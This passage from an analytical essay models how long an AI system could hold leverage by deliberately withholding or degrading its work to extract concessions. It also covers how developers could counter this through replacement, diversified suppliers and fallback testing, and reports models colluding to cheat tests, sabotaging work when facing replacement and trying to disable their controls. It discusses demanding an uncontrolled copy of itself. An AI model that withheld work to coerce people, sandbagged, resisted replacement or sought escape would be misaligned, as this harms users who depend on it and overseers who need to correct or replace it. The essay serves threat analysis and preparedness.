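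| Time until the decision | Half-life of 1 week | Half-life of 8 weeks | Half-life of 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.3 | 11.4 | 75 |
| Three weeks | 0.2 | 8.9 | 72 |
| 145 days | Almost nothing | 1.9 | 57 |

If the AI system's leverage halved every week, a government that needed three weeks to decide would have almost no reason left to concede by then. The system would do better to press a single firm whose managers could answer the same day. If the leverage took 52 weeks to halve, the system would keep most of it even through a decision as slow as the Hollywood studios'.

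People also have to notice that something is wrong before they look for substitutes. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had begun colluding to cheat in cybersecurity tests. AI systems might similarly work slowly or badly for weeks without anyone realising it was deliberate. But withholding can't win a concession while it is hidden, because nobody knows that the AI systems want one. Once they state a demand, people can start looking for substitutes.

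### Why leverage over users could grow and last

As a firm relies more on AI, it usually loses more in the first week of a cut-off and takes longer to adapt, and these effects multiply. Suppose a firm would lose €100,000 in the first week, and its weekly loss would halve every four weeks. A demand of €600,000 then opens no window, because the firm would lose only about €577,000 in total. If the firm gives the AI system more work and lets experienced staff go, the initial loss and the half-life might both double. The same demand would then open a window of about 15.5 weeks. If both doubled again, the window would last about 63 weeks.

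Human workers may become a weaker fallback even before AI takes over their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and firms invest less in skills they expect AI to replace. For example, a student who expects AI to do most bookkeeping has less reason to train as a bookkeeper, so the supply of human bookkeepers could shrink while AI still does only a small part of the job. Surveys of current AI use would then understate the difficulty of going back to people. Kulveit and colleagues infer this drop in investment from incentives rather than measurements, and training could remain worthwhile if skilled people earned more by working with AI.

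Competition makes it harder for one firm to limit its reliance on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose business to firms that give AI more authority. A manager may therefore see that the firm is becoming too dependent on AI and still conclude that it would lose too much business by cutting back.

### Why the people in charge could cut it short

If the developer can retrain or replace the refusing system, the cut-off ends when the new system is ready, which may be before people relearn the work. One example is the case with a half-life of 52 weeks and a demand worth six weeks of the initial loss.

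- If a working replacement takes six weeks, no window opens.
- If it takes 12 weeks, the window lasts about five weeks.
- If it takes 26 weeks, the window lasts about 18 weeks.

Without a replacement, the window for winning concessions would last about 190 weeks. So if the developer can reliably repair the AI system, the repair time may matter much more than how slowly people regain their skills.

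The developer would have a strong reason to try to replace the system. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that an AI system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property, so the owner may delete or reprogram it, and the state would probably help if the system resisted.

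An open refusal also shows people what the system is trying to get. A developer might have dismissed earlier signs of unwanted goals as errors, but the refusal would give its engineers a clear example to study and give other customers a reason to arrange alternatives. Conceding would also look riskier, because people would expect further demands.

The AI system might also be unable to keep what it won. Salib and Goldstein point out that owners can now break any promise they make to an AI system without legal penalty. Suppose a developer agreed to let the system use a tenth of its computers for its own purposes. Once customers had found substitutes, the developer could take the computers back, and a second refusal to work would do little harm. To avoid this, the AI system would have to demand something that people couldn't easily reverse, such as a copy of itself on computers outside their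 control. Granting that would be far more dangerous, so the system would have less time to win it, or no chance at all.

Competition between AI systems should weaken their leverage further. Mohseni shows that when an AI can buy an input from any of several identical human groups, none of the groups has leverage, however badly the AI needs the input. The same logic should apply when AI systems are the suppliers and people are the buyers. If several models can do the same work and have room for more customers, one model can demand very little by withholding its work unless the others withhold theirs too.

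These arguments all assume that people can get a system they can trust. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which AI models, told that a system with different goals would replace them, deliberately made subtle mistakes or tried to disable the controls on them. A retrained model might likewise pretend to cooperate, and its developer might not know whether the repair had worked. Lasting leverage is therefore most plausible if rivals also refuse, repairs fail and few people can still do the work, all at the same time.

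Reliance takes time to build, so people have time to limit it. A firm can see from its bills and records how much work it gives to each AI system. Regulators could cap that reliance, as they do with bank lending. In the EU, a bank generally can't lend more than a quarter of its core capital to one client. Such caps would miss some indirect reliance, such as when a firm's accountant and its software supplier both depend on the same model.

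An AI system that expected to become more useful might wait before refusing. But developers regularly replace old models with new ones, so it could be retired before its leverage peaked. Waiting would help only if its successors shared its goals or if it could prevent its replacement.

### What changes if both sides adapt

Mohseni's model can't show whether leverage fades during a dispute, because it is mainly about humans' leverage over AI and because it holds fixed, within each bargain, how much the AI needs humans and what each side would lose if they failed to agree. His assumption that humans lose leverage as AI advances therefore doesn't imply that an AI system could keep up a cut-off indefinitely.

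Adding time to the model could improve the humans' position. In the model, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power leaves humans hardly better off than they would be without a deal, unless it has to give them more to keep them productive. Suppose that without a deal, humans would at first lose half of the welfare they had before AI. They would then accept a deal that left them with about 50 per cent of that welfare. If the loss halved every eight weeks, the AI would have to offer about 75 per cent after eight weeks and 87.5 per cent after 16.

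Some losses might not shrink as people find substitutes. People can find another way to do their accounts, but that wouldn't return land or energy that an AI had taken from them.

The AI could also adapt during the dispute, for example by learning to run its data centres with robots, so that it needed humans less. In Mohseni's model, such independence never raises the share humans get and can lower it. A long dispute would therefore favour whichever side learned faster to manage without the other. Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so humans probably have the advantage. That might change if AI systems came to control much of their own supply chain.

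### Trade instead of threats

Salib and Goldstein would let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, to give them a peaceful way to get what they want. An AI system that wanted more computing power could then earn it by designing a vaccine, for example, instead of refusing to work until someone handed it over. Either side could sue if the other broke the deal.

Their main concern is violent conflict. In their example, each side gains 3 from every completed trade but could gain 5,000 by attacking a peaceful opponent. After 1,667 trades, peaceful exchange has earned each side more than an attack would have. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes every trade is equally valuable. If people found other suppliers and their gain per trade fell gradually, halving every 100 trades, their total gain would never exceed about 430. They would then have less reason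 to keep to the arrangement.

Salib and Goldstein think trade could stay valuable for a long time, even if AI systems became better than people at everything. An AI system short of computing power might still pay people to maintain its servers, because it could use its own capacity for something more valuable. But if energy were the scarce resource, people would compete with AI systems for energy they need to live, and the argument would fail.

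Contract rights would also give AI systems a lawful way to turn down work, so they would not end withholding. But a contract could require notice and make a sudden stop expensive, which would give customers time to prepare, much as OpenAI's notice did for Cursor.

### Losing influence without a refusal

AI might also reduce people's influence without any system making a threat. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, firms would need fewer employees, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens. People would find it harder to use strikes or boycotts to protect their interests.

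Supply never stops in this scenario, so no sudden loss pushes people to look for alternatives. The concession window doesn't apply because nobody demands a concession. Gradual change would give people more time to respond than a cut-off would, but it might never give them a clear moment to act. The share of income going to workers was also stable when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, so the main shift they fear had not yet appeared in that measure.

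### What users can do beforehand

A firm can shorten or close the window by testing its fallback before it needs it. The firm that would lose €100,000 in the first week, with its weekly loss halving every eight weeks, would lose €1.15 million in total from a lasting cut-off. If testing cut the half-life to four weeks, the total would fall to €577,000, and a demand for €600,000 would no longer be worth accepting. Tests costing €50,000 a year would pay for themselves if the yearly chance of such a cut-off were above about 9 per cent.

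Many firms would put the chance lower and skip the tests. But preparation also protects others, because an AI system has less to gain from withholding its work if most of its users can manage without it. Governments therefore have a reason to require tests where a cut-off would harm many people, as in hospitals or payment systems.

Using several suppliers shortens the window only if the others have room for extra work and don't stop at the same time. The firm has to pay for extra contracts, security checks and testing, and may lose a discount for buying everything from one company. It can keep the second supplier's system ready by giving it a small part of the real work every week. The AI system the firm is guarding against should not control the backups or the switch to the alternative.

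Keeping up human skills takes working time. Suppose a team handles 100 cases a week, and each takes one hour with AI or two without. If the team does ten of them without AI for practice, its weekly work rises from 100 hours to 110. A competitor that skips the practice saves those ten hours every week and loses nothing until its AI system stops.
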